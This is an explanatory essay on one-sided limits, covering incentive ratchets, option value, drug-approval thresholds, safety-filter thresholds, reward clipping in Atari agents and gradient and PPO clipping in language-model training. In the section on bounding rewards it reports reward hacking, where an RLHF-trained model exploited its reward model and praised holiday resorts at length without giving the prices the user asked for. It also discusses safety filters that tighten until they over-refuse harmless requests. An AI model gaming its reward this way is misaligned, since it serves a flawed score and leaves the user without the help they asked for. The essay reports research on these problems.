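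Schools usually lack this kind of escape. Some accountability schemes judge a school by how much its pupils improve, so a high score this year makes next year's improvement harder to achieve. This affects a school that will teach the same pupils for several more years, but not one whose pupils are about to leave. Macartney (2016) tested whether this matters in *The Dynamic Effects of Educational Accountability* by comparing schools that cover different grades. Schools with less time left to influence their pupils' results distorted their teaching less, which Macartney considers compelling evidence of a ratchet effect.

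Trust also seems to matter. SF Magazine's *Reversing the Ratchet Effect* describes a study by Bol and Lill of bank managers who had already met their target for the year. Managers who had little trust in their supervisors let their performance fall by 13 percent from the previous quarter, while performance rose by 2 percent where trust was high. Bol and Lill also found that supervisors raised targets less in high-trust relationships, so the managers' trust may have been well founded.

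People can adapt to a ratchet only if they notice it. Abeler, Huffman and Raymond (2023), in *Incentive Complexity, Bounded Rationality and Effort Provision*, persuaded a warehouse company to impose a ratchet on randomly chosen workers. The workers' bonus depended on their speed relative to a target, and the company used their current speed to set later targets. Abeler and colleagues calculated that workers who fully understood the scheme would slow down by at least 5.5 percent. In a trial with 1,294 new workers, output fell by 0.1 percent, a change indistinguishable from zero. In a second trial, with 1,447 workers over ten months, it fell by 1 percent.

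The workers did respond to money, as their output had risen by 12.5 percent when the company added bonuses with fixed target rates to their hourly pay. The problem was the scheme's complexity. When Abeler and colleagues gave warehouse workers an online task with the same kind of incentives, only 19 percent mentioned the effect on later targets when describing the best strategy, compared with 44 percent for a simpler version.

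These experiments suggest that workers hold back when they understand that success will make their own future harder and have no good way out. The warehouse result supports the sceptics in one respect and weakens their case in another. The feared loss of output barely appeared, but only because workers didn't see the ratchet, which also meant they couldn't restrain it.

### Corrections that come late

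Those who blame the limit can grant that systems usually have restoring forces, but reply that many of these arrive only as a crisis or a wholesale rewrite of the rules. Sweden's public spending fell from 60 percent of GDP in 1980 to 54.3 percent in 2006. But Durevall and Henrekson, who reject the ratchet as a general theory, note that this took severe economic crises, even though many observers saw large government discouraging work and investment by the mid-1970s. Similarly, the Vancouver exchange corrected its index in a single step only after nearly two years.

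Late correction can leave a system much further off course than steady correction. The capped random walk in the first section settled at about −5 when a 5 percent pull acted at every step. If it is instead reset to zero every 100 steps, with no pull in between, it averages about −12.5 and reaches about −25 just before each reset. Anyone who watches only the first 50 steps will see no correction.

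Some corrections also stop the drift without reversing it. The new rule for the British state pension, for example, leaves in place everything the pension will have gained relative to earnings by 2029–30.

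## The view that unequal limits are right when errors have unequal costs

Steve Webb defended the triple lock by saying that the pension was supposed to rise. Defenders of other unequal limits can likewise accept that a limit moves a system to one side, with nothing to pull it back, and deny that this is a fault. If mistakes in one direction do far more damage than mistakes in the other, a limit that treats both directions alike will do more harm than an unequal one.

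### Where to set the threshold

Consider a safety filter that must block or allow each request to an AI system. Blocking a harmless request is a false positive, with a cost of c_FP. Allowing a harmful one is a false negative, with a cost of c_FN. If a request has a probability *p* of being harmful, blocking it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × c_FP, and allowing it has an expected cost of *p* × c_FN. Blocking is cheaper when

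$$p > \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP} + c_{FN}}$$

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) sets out the general principle of choosing the decision with the lowest expected cost. *Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) derives from it the probability above which a case should be classified as positive. This threshold is 50 percent if the two kinds of error are equally costly, and 1 percent if a false positive costs 1 and a false negative costs 99.

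A filter that blocks any request with more than a 1 percent chance of harm will block many that are almost certainly harmless. This threshold makes sense if allowing a harmful request is 99 times as bad as blocking a harmless one. Suppose 10,000 requests each carry a 2 percent chance of harm, so that about 200 are harmful. Blocking them all makes about 9,800 mistakes. Allowing them all makes only about 200, but those are as bad as 19,800 wrongly blocked requests, so blocking is the better choice.

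The result depends on both the cost estimate and the probabilities. If a false negative cost less than 49 times as much as a false positive, allowing all 10,000 requests would cost less than blocking them. *To do or not to do* (2021) points out that the threshold works only with calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 2 percent of the requests rated at 2 percent are harmful. A score that only ranks requests from safest to most dangerous is not enough. If only 0.5 percent of these requests were harmful, blocking them all would cost 9,950 and allowing them all would cost 4,950.

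A filter that better distinguishes risky requests from safer ones reduces the total cost at the same threshold. Suppose it can tell that half of the requests have a 3.5 percent chance of causing harm and the other half 0.5 percent. It then blocks only the first half, and the total cost falls from 9,800 to 7,300.

### When a mistake cannot be undone

The threshold rule treats every mistake as final, but people can correct some mistakes later. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that this difference should affect the decision. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2008), retells Arrow and Fisher's example of a virgin redwood forest, which the authorities can preserve for recreation or open to clear-cut logging. They do not yet know how much the forest will be worth to later generations,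 and they cannot restore it once it is cut down.

Suppose logging a forest earns 10 now, and the cleared land will be worth 50 to the next generation. If left standing, the forest will be worth either 0 or 90 to that generation, with equal chance, for an average of 45. If nobody will ever learn which, the authorities should log now, for a total of 60, because waiting would bring at most 50.

Suppose instead that the next generation will know the forest's value before it has to choose. It will keep a forest worth 90 and log one worth nothing, which gives it 90 or 50, an average of 70. Waiting is then worth 10 more than logging now. The prospect of learning raises the value of waiting from 50 to 70, and economists call this increase of 20 the option value. If people could restore a logged forest for free, logging now would be best again, because it would bring in 10 and leave the next generation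 with the same choice.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, prove the result for an all-or-nothing choice. They also assume that people will learn the forest's value whether or not they develop it. If people could learn its value only by developing some of it, they would learn nothing by waiting.

Their partly hypothetical example concerns a wild relative of corn that grows in a remote part of Mexico and might help breeders produce a perennial crop. They put the expected future benefits at $3.11 billion for developing the land and $0.76 billion for preserving it. The option value is $0.328 billion, so development should go ahead only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount. An extra requirement of this size would stop some projects but not most.

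The argument supports leaning towards the reversible choice while there is more to learn. Once the next generation knows that the forest is worth nothing to them, the argument no longer supports protecting it. A limit that stays in force after the answer is known needs another justification.

### Ratchets adopted on purpose

Some laws forbid movement in one direction altogether. Under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, each country submits a new pledge every five years. Article 4.3 provides that the new pledge "will represent a progression beyond" the current one and reflect the country's highest possible ambition. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice interpreted this as a binding requirement that pledges become more demanding over time.

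In *The International Court of Justice on the Mitigation Obligations*, Rajamani doubts that interpretation. The treaty's provisions on cutting emissions use "shall" for obligations, so she takes "will" as a prediction that carries a strong expectation. Enforcement is weak in any case, because the treaty's compliance committee can hold a country to account for failing to submit a pledge, but not for what the pledge contains.

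Under a related idea that environmental lawyers call non-regression, governments may strengthen existing protections but not weaken them. France added it to its environmental code in 2016. Parliament can make exceptions because the principle is ordinary legislation. In 2020, parliament temporarily let sugar-beet growers use a group of pesticides that France had banned two years earlier.

The case for such ratchets is that governments will often be tempted to relax climate policy, because they pay for it now while most of the benefits come later and go to other countries. Allowing pledges to move only upward also makes sense because, as Rajamani notes, they so far fall short of what the treaty's temperature goal requires.

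A ratchet on pledges gives a government a reason to start low and improve slowly if it expects each pledge to become the minimum for the next. Soviet planners discovered the same weakness. The requirement of highest possible ambition is meant to counter this, but other countries cannot easily check what is possible for a government that does not want to disclose it.

Deliberate ratchets also conflict with the argument from irreversibility. Arrow and Fisher favored caution because it preserves the freedom to choose later, and a ratchet removes some of that freedom. A strict non-regression rule keeps a protection even if it proves useless. The French version reduces this risk by tying the required improvement to current scientific and technical knowledge.

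### The risks of inaction

*Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) argues against the idea that governments should regulate any possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. Sunstein argues that the precautionary principle offers no guidance because regulation and inaction both carry risks, so it forbids both. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Ground-level ozone appears to cause serious illness, but there is also evidence that it reduces skin cancer and cataracts. Slow drug approval protects patients from bad drugs but also delays their access to good ones.

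This objection is strong against anyone who counts only one kind of error, but the threshold rule includes both. Even with costs of 1 and 99, it allows a request that carries a 0.5 percent chance of harm. Sunstein himself considers weaker forms of precaution sensible, including the idea that a government need not wait for certainty before acting.

He raises a similar difficulty about irreversibility. A country that spends heavily on cutting emissions cannot get the money back if the danger turns out to be small, so acting early and waiting both close off options. The OECD makes the same point about equipment with only one use, such as a fishing fleet. When both choices are partly irreversible, option value alone does not determine which to favor, and someone has to estimate the possible losses from each.

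Sunstein still treats irreversibility as relevant. In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), he proposed that regulators who know little about an irreversible harm should pay to keep the option of preventing it later. In the 2008 essay, he judged that the irreversible losses from climate change justify irreversible spending on larger cuts in emissions.

### The best threshold for approving a drug

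*Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) estimates the costs of approving ineffective drugs and of rejecting effective ones in the United States. By convention, an ineffective drug may have no more than a 2.5 percent chance of passing a trial, however deadly the disease. The paper calculates what that limit should be for 25 leading causes of death.

They measured harm per patient on a scale from 0, for full health, to 1, for death. They set the harm of approving an ineffective drug at 0.07, their estimate of the average harm from the adverse effects of medical treatment. The harm of rejecting an effective drug was that of the disease, which they estimated from deaths and years of disability as 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. They assumed that each drug had an even chance of working. They also counted harm during the trial, both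 to participants who receive an ineffective drug and to everyone who must wait for an effective one. Then they calculated the combination of trial size and threshold that minimized the total expected harm.

The best threshold was looser than the usual 2.5 percent for 20 of the 25 diseases and stricter for the other five, including diabetes and breast cancer. It was 27.9 percent for pancreatic cancer, 16.6 percent for cirrhosis of the liver and 1.2 percent for prostate cancer. The published version, *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019), gives ranges of 23.9 to 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer and 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

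The table shows the 2015 model's results for 100 effective and 100 ineffective drugs for each disease. The trials stay at the best size for that disease, and only the threshold changes. The last column is the number of each type of mistake multiplied by its cost per patient, summed over the two types.

| Disease and threshold | Ineffective drugs approved | Effective drugs rejected | Harm from mistakes |
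|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer, usual 2.5% | 2.5 | 19 | 13.8 |
| Pancreatic cancer, best 27.9% | 28 | 1.2 | 2.8 |
| Prostate cancer, usual 2.5% | 2.5 | 0.9 | 0.22 |
| Prostate cancer, best 1.2% | 1.2 | 1.8 | 0.18 |

For pancreatic cancer, the usual threshold does almost five times as much harm as the best one. For prostate cancer it makes little difference.

The threshold rule explains why the figure for pancreatic cancer is so loose. Wrongly rejecting a drug does about ten times as much harm as wrongly approving one, which justifies an unequal limit that favors approval. Under the rule, a regulator should approve any drug whose chance of being ineffective is below 0.71/(0.71 + 0.07), or 91 percent. In a trial of the same size, a drug that only just passes at the usual threshold has an 82 percent chance of working, and so only an 18 percent chance of being ineffective.

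These figures depend on debatable assumptions. If only one drug in ten worked, the best threshold for pancreatic cancer would fall to roughly 9 percent with a trial of the same size, still well above 2.5 percent. Regulators could base that starting probability on earlier trials. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA's draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which combine such probabilities with a trial's results, describes the probabilities as information from before the study. The model also uses the same figure for side effects for every drug and ignores the money that patients and insurers would spend on treatments that don't work.

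### Fixed thresholds and moving ones

Regulators may also face unequal costs of their own. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) argues that the FDA suffers more for approving a bad drug than for refusing a good one. Newspapers can name the people a bad drug killed, but nobody can identify the patients a good drug would have saved. A regulator in this position may set its threshold too strictly, and may keep tightening it.

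A fixed one-sided limit can be too strict without drifting. A filter with a fixed 1 percent threshold may block thousands of harmless requests a day, but these errors do not accumulate in the rule, because the results of one decision are not the starting point for the next.

Suppose the operator cuts the threshold by a tenth whenever a harmful request gets through, and never raises it after blocking a harmless one. After ten misses, the threshold is 0.35 percent. That would be right if a false negative were about 286 times as bad as a false positive, but it is still only 99 times as bad.

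The operator is reacting to events that would happen even with a perfect threshold. Of the requests that carry a 0.5 percent chance of harm, one in 200 will turn out to be harmful, and the rule allows these requests because blocking the other 199 would be worse than letting the one through. A miss alone therefore doesn't show that the threshold is too loose. As the filter tightens, it misses fewer harmful requests, so the drift slows, but nothing reverses it.

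An operator can avoid this drift by adjusting the threshold in response to both kinds of error, in proportion to their costs. Suppose the operator learns which requests near the threshold were harmful, then lowers the threshold 99 small steps for each harmful one and raises it one step for each harmless one. If 1 percent of these requests are harmful, every hundred produce 99 steps down and 99 steps up, so the threshold stays the same on average. If 2 percent are harmful, every hundred produce 198 steps down and 98 up, so the filter tightens, as it should.

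The steps are very unequal, but together they act as a restoring force. In practice, though, a blocked harmless request usually leaves no evidence that it was harmless, which is one reason to measure over-refusal directly when asking whether safety filters tighten over time.

### What the three views disagree about

Much of the dispute between the three views comes down to questions of fact, and the answers can differ from one system to another.

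- **Does the limit cause the movement?** If the system moves just as far without the limit, under the same pushes, the sceptics are right about the cause.
- **Does the movement stop?** As with the capped random walks, the first few steps rarely settle this.
- **Does it pass the point that the costs justify?** Answering this requires an estimate of both costs and of how often each error occurs. A filter that starts out too lax does less harm as it tightens, until it reaches the right threshold, and more harm if it continues.

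For the triple lock, the first question has a clear answer when wage growth varies, and the change planned for 2030 will largely settle the second. The third is still open because ministers never said how high the pension should be relative to wages.

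## Capping rewards and gradients: when equal limits favour one side

Applying the same limit to rises and falls can make a quantity drift if they differ in size. For example, a quantity that rises by 3 a quarter of the time and falls by 1 otherwise has an average change of zero. Capping changes at 1 in both directions reduces every rise from 3 to 1 but doesn't affect the falls, so the average change becomes 1/4 − 3/4 = −0.5. After 100 steps, the quantity is about 50 below where it started. A cap of 2 halves the drift, and a cap of 3 removes it because no change is larger than 3.

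In machine learning, such caps are called clipping. Engineers clip both the rewards an AI system receives and the updates that change it during training, and either kind of clipping can be as lopsided as in this example.

### What clipped rewards did to Atari agents

The best-known case is DQN, a DeepMind system that learned to play 49 Atari video games with the same settings for each. The games score on very different scales. In *Human-level Control through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2015) therefore replaced every reward above 1 with 1 and every reward below −1 with −1 during training. They then tested the agents on the unmodified games.

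The table shows how those bounds can reverse a choice.

| Choice | True average reward | Average with rewards clipped |
|---|---|---|
| A certain reward of 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A 20% chance of 10, otherwise nothing | 2 | 0.2 |
| Doing nothing | 0 | 0 |
| A 90% chance of 1 and a 10% chance of −20 | −1.1 | 0.8 |

An upper cap on rewards favors safe choices. A 20 percent chance of 10 is worth more on average than a certain 1, but if rewards are capped at 1, the certain 1 looks five times as good. A floor on losses favors reckless choices, because a gamble that loses money on average can look nearly as good as a certain 1 when no loss can count for more than 1.

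An agent trained on clipped rewards moves towards whatever policy collects the most clipped reward, and stops there. Further training won't correct this shift, because a loss of 20 and a loss of 1 are the same after clipping.

Floors on losses also appear in the training of language models. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes a reward for solving a mathematics problem that subtracts 0.3 if the model goes in circles without reaching the answer and 0.5 if it fails to present a final answer in the required format. The total cannot fall below zero. An answer that earns 0.5 for partial progress but lacks the required format therefore scores zero, and the penalty for going in circles cannot lower its score further.

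### PopArt and the ghosts of Ms. Pac-Man

In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, a ghost can be worth 1,600 points and a pellet 25. DQN's clipping reduced both rewards to 1, so the agent gained no more from eating a ghost than from eating a pellet. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues, 2016) explains that in most Atari games, clipping makes an agent maximize how often it is rewarded instead of its total reward.

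Their replacement, PopArt, rescales instead of cutting. DQN learns by predicting future rewards, and PopArt keeps a running estimate of the mean μ and spread σ of the values it has to predict. The network learns the normalized value

$$\tilde{Y} = \frac{Y - \mu}{\sigma}$$

and the program converts its output back to game points when it needs them. Dividing everything by the same σ keeps a difference of 1,600 points 64 times as large as a difference of 25.

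Changing σ would normally disturb what the network has already learned. If μ is 0 and σ is 10, an output of 0.5 stands for 5 points, but if σ then jumps to 100, the same output stands for 50. PopArt avoids this by dividing the weights of the network's last layer by 10 at the same time, so the output becomes 0.05 and still stands for 5 points. PopArt also updates its estimates of μ and σ with each new value before the network learns from that value. When the estimates move by one part in 10,000 at each step, no normalized value can exceed 100, however large the reward.

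Van Hasselt and colleagues compared PopArt with reward clipping on 57 games. In Ms. Pac-Man, the PopArt agent learned to hunt ghosts and scored more than the clipped agent. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which brings many points and opens the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, and this safer play scored more in the long run. Both agents planned only a dozen or so seconds ahead, so the PopArt agent accounted for the large reward but not the harder level that followed.

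PopArt did at least as well as clipping on 32 of the games. The average improvement was 34 percent but the median was only 0.4 percent, so a few large gains account for most of the average. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) trained one agent with PopArt on all 57 games. The agent's median score was 110 percent of a human's with clipped rewards and 101 percent with unclipped rewards. Without PopArt, the same agent reached barely 60 percent with clipped rewards and close to zero with unclipped rewards.

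PopArt thus made clipping unnecessary, but clipping remained a good choice for Atari. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) found that clipping raised the mean score, and explained that counting rewards regardless of their size happens to suit the design of many of these games. Atari scores alone therefore don't show the harm clipping could do where a rare reward or loss matters more than all the common ones.

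PopArt doesn't work at every reward scale. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) tested it on Catch, a simple game. With every reward multiplied by 1,000, the agent scored 0.996 with PopArt and 0.002 without it. With rewards divided by 1,000, the agent failed to learn with or without it.

### Bounding rewards on purpose

When a language model is trained on scores from a reward model that imitates human preferences, very high scores are often mistakes, because the language model may have found answers that the reward model overrates. This is called reward hacking. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asked for help comparing the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas. The trained model praised Caribbean beaches and resorts at length and gave no prices.

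Fu and colleagues propose a reward that flattens out as the score rises. If *r* is the reward model's score for an answer and *r*_ref its score for an answer from the starting model, the reward is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r - r_{\text{ref}})}}$$

which always lies between 0 and 1. An answer that matches the reference gets 0.5, and one that beats it by 2 points gets 0.88. Going from 8 points ahead to 10 adds only 0.0003. The curve is symmetric, but training pushes scores up, so the upper end does most of the limiting.

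Researchers trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google language model, with PPO and several kinds of reward. Another language model then judged how often each trained model's answers beat the starting model's, with an adjustment for answer length.

| Reward | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Unchanged scores | 0.1% |
| Scores clipped to within one standard deviation of their running mean | 0.0% |
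| Scores rescaled to between 0 and 1 by their running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| The flattening curve | 70.8% |

Clipping probably failed because its bounds moved with the scores. As training raised the average score, the upper bound rose too, so the model could keep increasing its scores. In a separate test, fixed upper bounds did reduce reward hacking, and lower ones reduced it more.

A ceiling discards information about which of two high-scoring answers is better, but Fu and colleagues found that little of that information was reliable. The reward model's preference scores matched the judge's verdicts up to about 0.8 and less closely above that. A high score is therefore a poor reason to optimize further, and the bias towards safe choices that hurt the agent in Ms. Pac-Man becomes useful. This supports the view that unequal limits are right when one kind of error does more harm than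 the other.

The benefit was smaller in other settings. With GRPO, Llama 3.1-8B showed reward hacking with or without the curve, but its final win rate was about 62 percent with the curve and 52 percent without it. Qwen3-4B showed no sustained reward hacking, and did slightly better under GRPO with unchanged scores (84 percent) than with the curve (81 percent). Fu and colleagues attribute much of the curve's benefit to its effect on the critic, a second network that PPO uses to predict rewards and that very large rewards can destabilize. GRPO has no critic. The curve also did little to raise the best win rate a model reached during training, and mainly helped the model stay near that level for longer.

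### Clipped gradients and lopsided data

Models learn by small steps that reduce their error on examples. The gradient measures how the error changes with each of the model's parameters, and so determines the direction and size of the step. One unusual example can produce a huge gradient and ruin earlier learning, so engineers often shorten any gradient *g* longer than a chosen length *c*:

$$\text{clip}_c(g) = \min\left(1, \frac{c}{\|g\|}\right) g$$

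Capping a gradient never changes its direction, but capping each example's gradient can change the direction of their average. A model with one parameter, *x*, shows how. It learns to predict a number that is 0 in three quarters of the examples and 4 in the rest, and the squared error is smallest when *x* is the average, 1. Each example pulls *x* towards its own value with a force equal to the distance between them. When *x* is 1, each zero pulls it down by 1 and each four pulls it up by 3, as in the example that opened this section. There are three times as many zeros as fours, so the pulls balance and *x* stays at 1.

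A cap of 1 upsets the balance, and *x* drifts down. As it approaches 0 the zeros pull less hard, while the fours still pull at the cap, so the drift stops where

$$\tfrac{3}{4}x = \tfrac{1}{4} \times 1$$

or at *x* = 1/3. A cap of 2 stops it at 2/3, and a cap of 3 leaves it at 1. A very tight cap takes it almost to 0, because every example then pulls about equally hard whatever its distance. The model has begun to count examples instead of averaging them, much as the clipped Atari agent counted rewards.

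Koloskova, Hendrikx and Stich (2023), in *Revisiting Gradient Clipping*, worked out how large this error can be in general. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise in the gradients, training can stall where the true gradient is still of the order of

$$\min\left(\sigma,\ \frac{\sigma^2}{c}\right)$$

and smaller steps do not remove the error. Once the cap is well above σ, doubling it halves this worst case.

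A method that adjusts its own cap can also settle in the wrong place. *Understanding Practical Optimization in Machine Learning* (2026) shows this for a cap set at a fixed percentile of the gradients' sizes, even when that percentile is the median. In the example with zeros and fours, a median cap equals the pull of the zeros, so it shrinks as *x* falls, and *x* goes all the way to 0.

The bias disappears if the gradients contain no noise, since clipping then only slows progress. It also disappears if the noise is symmetric or has a maximum size below the cap. Larger batches reduce the bias, because averaging many examples before clipping makes the noise smaller and, as *Nonlinear Stochastic Gradient Descent and Heavy-tailed Noise* (2024) notes, more symmetric. In the same example with batches of 16, a cap of 1 clips fewer than one update in 100 when *x* is at 1, and the average pull there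 is −0.002 instead of −0.5.

Private training cannot use this remedy in the same way. To prevent a model from revealing whether a particular person's data was in its training set, engineers limit, or clip, each example's gradient separately and add noise. Koloskova and colleagues cite a finding by Bagdasaryan and colleagues that groups with few examples tend to have larger gradients, so clipping reduces the influence of these groups most, although they already have the least.

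How much this bias matters in practice depends on how skewed real gradients are. *Understanding Gradient Clipping in Private SGD* (2020) found that gradients tend to be symmetric on real datasets, so the bias is small, and that some kinds of skew even speed up learning. When extreme gradients are common enough, the variance of the gradients is infinite. *Bias-Variance Trade-off for Clipped Stochastic First-Order Methods* (2025) shows that clipping makes the variance finite but adds some bias. An engineer may reasonably accept a slightly off-centre result if the model would otherwise never settle.

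### Equal bounds around an off-centre ratio

In image generators, the skew can come from the mathematics of the model itself. These systems turn random noise into a picture over several steps, and the training methods discussed here reward them for good pictures. After an update, the program divides the new probability of each step by the old one. PPO-style clipping stops raising the probability of a well-scored picture once this ratio passes an upper bound, such as 1.2, and stops lowering the probability of a poorly scored picture once the ratio falls below a lower bound, such as 0.8.

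The noise in each step follows a normal distribution. If an update shifts the model's prediction by *d* standard deviations of that noise, the logarithm of the ratio is

$$\log w = dz - \frac{d^2}{2}$$

where *z* is a random draw with an average of zero. The ratio itself averages 1, but a few large values balance many small ones, so its logarithm averages −*d*²/2. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *TMPO*, a method for training image generators, remove this shift by adding *d*²/2 back. The table shows the effect for a shift of one standard deviation.

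| | Ratios above 1.2 | Ratios below 0.8 | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25% | 61% | 1 |
| Re-centred | 43% | 41% | 1.65 |

Re-centring makes the two bounds bind about equally often, but the ratio no longer averages 1. Li and colleagues accept this because the clipping works better when the logarithms are centred.

Li and colleagues took the correction from *GRPO-Guard* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which measured the imbalance in an existing method, Flow-GRPO. At the last step of making a picture, many ratios fell below the lower bound but none exceeded the upper one. The limit therefore restrained updates that made bad pictures less likely, but not those that made good pictures more likely. Li and colleagues instead describe the harm as suppression of the signal from high-reward pictures, which is harder to reconcile with how the clipping rule works.

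Wang and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to produce legible text in its images. Text accuracy was 94 percent with Flow-GRPO and 93 percent with their method. On a combined measure of image quality, where the model scored 1 before this training, it scored 0.88 after Flow-GRPO and 0.99 after their method. The full method also evens out the spread of the ratios and the size of updates across steps, and it used a different learning rate, so the difference cannot all be attributed to re-centring. Without the other two corrections, re-centring still reduced the loss of quality considerably. TMPO's experiments do not test re-centring separately.

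Balancing the limit did not make the reward more accurate. When Wang and colleagues rewarded the same model for placing the right objects in a picture, image quality still fell to 0.89 with their method, though it fell further, to 0.84, with Flow-GRPO.

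## Does clipping make a language model's outputs less varied, whatever the reward?

Language models trained with PPO or GRPO have the same kind of clip as the image generators, usually with bounds of 20 percent either way. The effect is skewed here because, at most points in a text, one token is nearly certain and thousands of others are very unlikely, and equal percentage bounds restrict the unlikely ones far more. When the rewards are random, equal bounds lower entropy in all three families of pretrained models researchers have tested. Real rewards often lower entropy too, and the experiments so far do not show how much of the fall comes from the clip.

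### What the clip stops

In each round of training, the model writes a batch of answers and the training program then updates it several times on that batch. For each token, PPO and GRPO try to maximize

$$\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\ 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}},\ 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}})\,A\big)$$

Here *r* is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer, and *A* is the advantage. The two values of ε set the bounds on *r*, and both are usually 0.2. The first product, *rA*, grows when a rewarded token becomes more likely or a penalized one less likely. In the second product, the clip function replaces any *r* outside the bounds with the nearer bound. The program uses the smaller of the two products.

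| Ratio *r* | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective for a rewarded token (*A* = 1) | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Objective for a penalized token (*A* = −1) | −0.8 | −0.9 | −1.1 | −1.3 |

For a rewarded token, the objective stops growing once *r* reaches 1.2, so the token no longer pushes its probability up. If the probability has fallen instead, even below the lower bound, training still pushes it back up. A penalized token stops pushing its probability down once *r* falls to 0.8, but training still pushes the probability down if it has risen. So only one bound applies to each token. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) calls the limit on rewarded tokens clip-high and the limit on penalized tokens clip-low.

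At the first update of a round, every *r* is exactly 1, so the limits can bind only from the second update on. When the round ends, the updated model generates the next batch and *r* starts again from 1, so the clip resembles a limit on how fast the model can change.

### Rare tokens meet the bounds first

With ε at 0.2, any token with a probability above 83.3 percent has a ceiling above 100 percent, which it can never reach. At 85 percent, for example, the ceiling is 102 percent. A token at 2 percent has a ceiling of 2.4 percent. Even if training rewarded it in every round and it rose exactly to its ceiling each time, it would need 18 rounds to reach 50 percent.

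*DAPO* (2025), a paper from ByteDance and Tsinghua University about a training method of the same name, makes this argument. As evidence, it reports that the tokens that hit the upper bound had an average probability below 20 percent.

Any token can reach the lower bound, but a likely token's raw score must fall much further to get there. A model computes a raw score for each token and converts the scores into probabilities. Training must lower a token's score by 0.98 relative to the others to take it from 85 percent to its floor of 68 percent, but only by 0.23 to take it from 2 percent to 1.6 percent. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR*, counted clipped tokens during the first ten steps of a GRPO run and found that most had low probabilities.

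They also sort updates into four kinds by their effect on entropy. The table adds where the clip steps in.

| | Rewarded | Penalized |
|---|---|---|
| Likely token | Entropy falls | Entropy rises |
| Unlikely token | Entropy rises, until clip-high stops it | Entropy falls, until clip-low stops it |

Clip-high therefore mostly blocks updates that would have made the model's outputs more varied, and clip-low mostly blocks updates that would have made them less varied. With equal bounds, the net effect depends on which limit blocks more.

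### Splitting the change in entropy

Park and colleagues worked out how much each limit contributes. Let *s* be how surprising a token is compared with the average token at that point in the text:

$$s = -\log \pi(\text{token}) - H$$

where π is the policy and *H* its entropy. Leaving out a factor for how often the model reaches that point, one small update changes entropy by approximately

$$\eta\Big(\underbrace{E[A\,s]}_{\text{reward}} \;+\; \underbrace{p\,E[A^-s \mid r < 1-\varepsilon_{\text{low}}]}_{\text{clip-low}} \;-\; \underbrace{q\,E[A^+s \mid r > 1+\varepsilon_{\text{high}}]}_{\text{clip-high}}\Big)$$

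Here *E* is an average over tokens drawn from the policy, and η is the step size. *A*⁺ is the advantage where it is positive and zero elsewhere, and *A*⁻ is the size of the advantage where it is negative. The probabilities that a token has passed the lower and upper bounds are *p* and *q*, respectively. The reward term is the change that would occur without clipping. The second term cancels the penalties blocked by clip-low, and the third cancels the rewards blocked by clip-high.

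This formula is for the natural policy gradient, an idealized update that is easier to analyze than the optimizers that engineers use. Park and colleagues found the same three parts for the ordinary policy gradient.

Suppose a coin flip decides each reward. The advantage *A* is then independent of the token the model chose, so the average of the product of *A* and *s* is the product of their averages. Since the average of *A* is zero, the reward term is zero. The pushes balance, as they did in the capped random walk, so any remaining trend must come from the clip, within the accuracy of the approximation.

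The sign of each clip term depends on whether the clipped tokens are more surprising than average. If one token has a probability of 99 percent and ten others have 0.1 percent each, the average surprise, or entropy, is 0.11 bits, while each rare token has a surprise of about 10 bits. If clipping affects only the rare tokens, every clipped token is more surprising than average, so clip-low raises entropy and clip-high lowers it.

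If all tokens are equally likely, each is exactly as surprising as the average, so *s* is zero for every token and both clip terms vanish, whichever tokens are clipped. Park and colleagues tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, after setting its weights at random so that its choices were close to uniform. With bounds of 0.2, clipping almost never took effect, so they tightened the bounds to 0.02. Over 30 passes through the data, entropy varied by only about 0.00005.

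The proof of the signs covers a single update on one sample and requires one token to hold enough of the probability. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and small updates, that token needs a probability of at least about 98.7 percent. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct gave one token at least 99 percent at 63 percent of the positions in its answers to grade-school mathematics problems. After 360 training steps, it did so at 86 percent of positions. Llama 3 70B, a much larger model from Meta, did so at 50 percent of positions on the same kind of problem before any such training. The proof therefore covers at least half of the positions, and the case for the rest depends on experiments.

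### Rewards from a coin flip

Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on the same mathematics problems but assigned each reward by coin flip. With both bounds at 0.2, entropy fell. Tightening the upper bound or loosening the lower one reduced entropy, and the opposite changes raised it. When they removed the upper bound and kept the lower one at 0.2, entropy rose during training. All results are averages over three runs.

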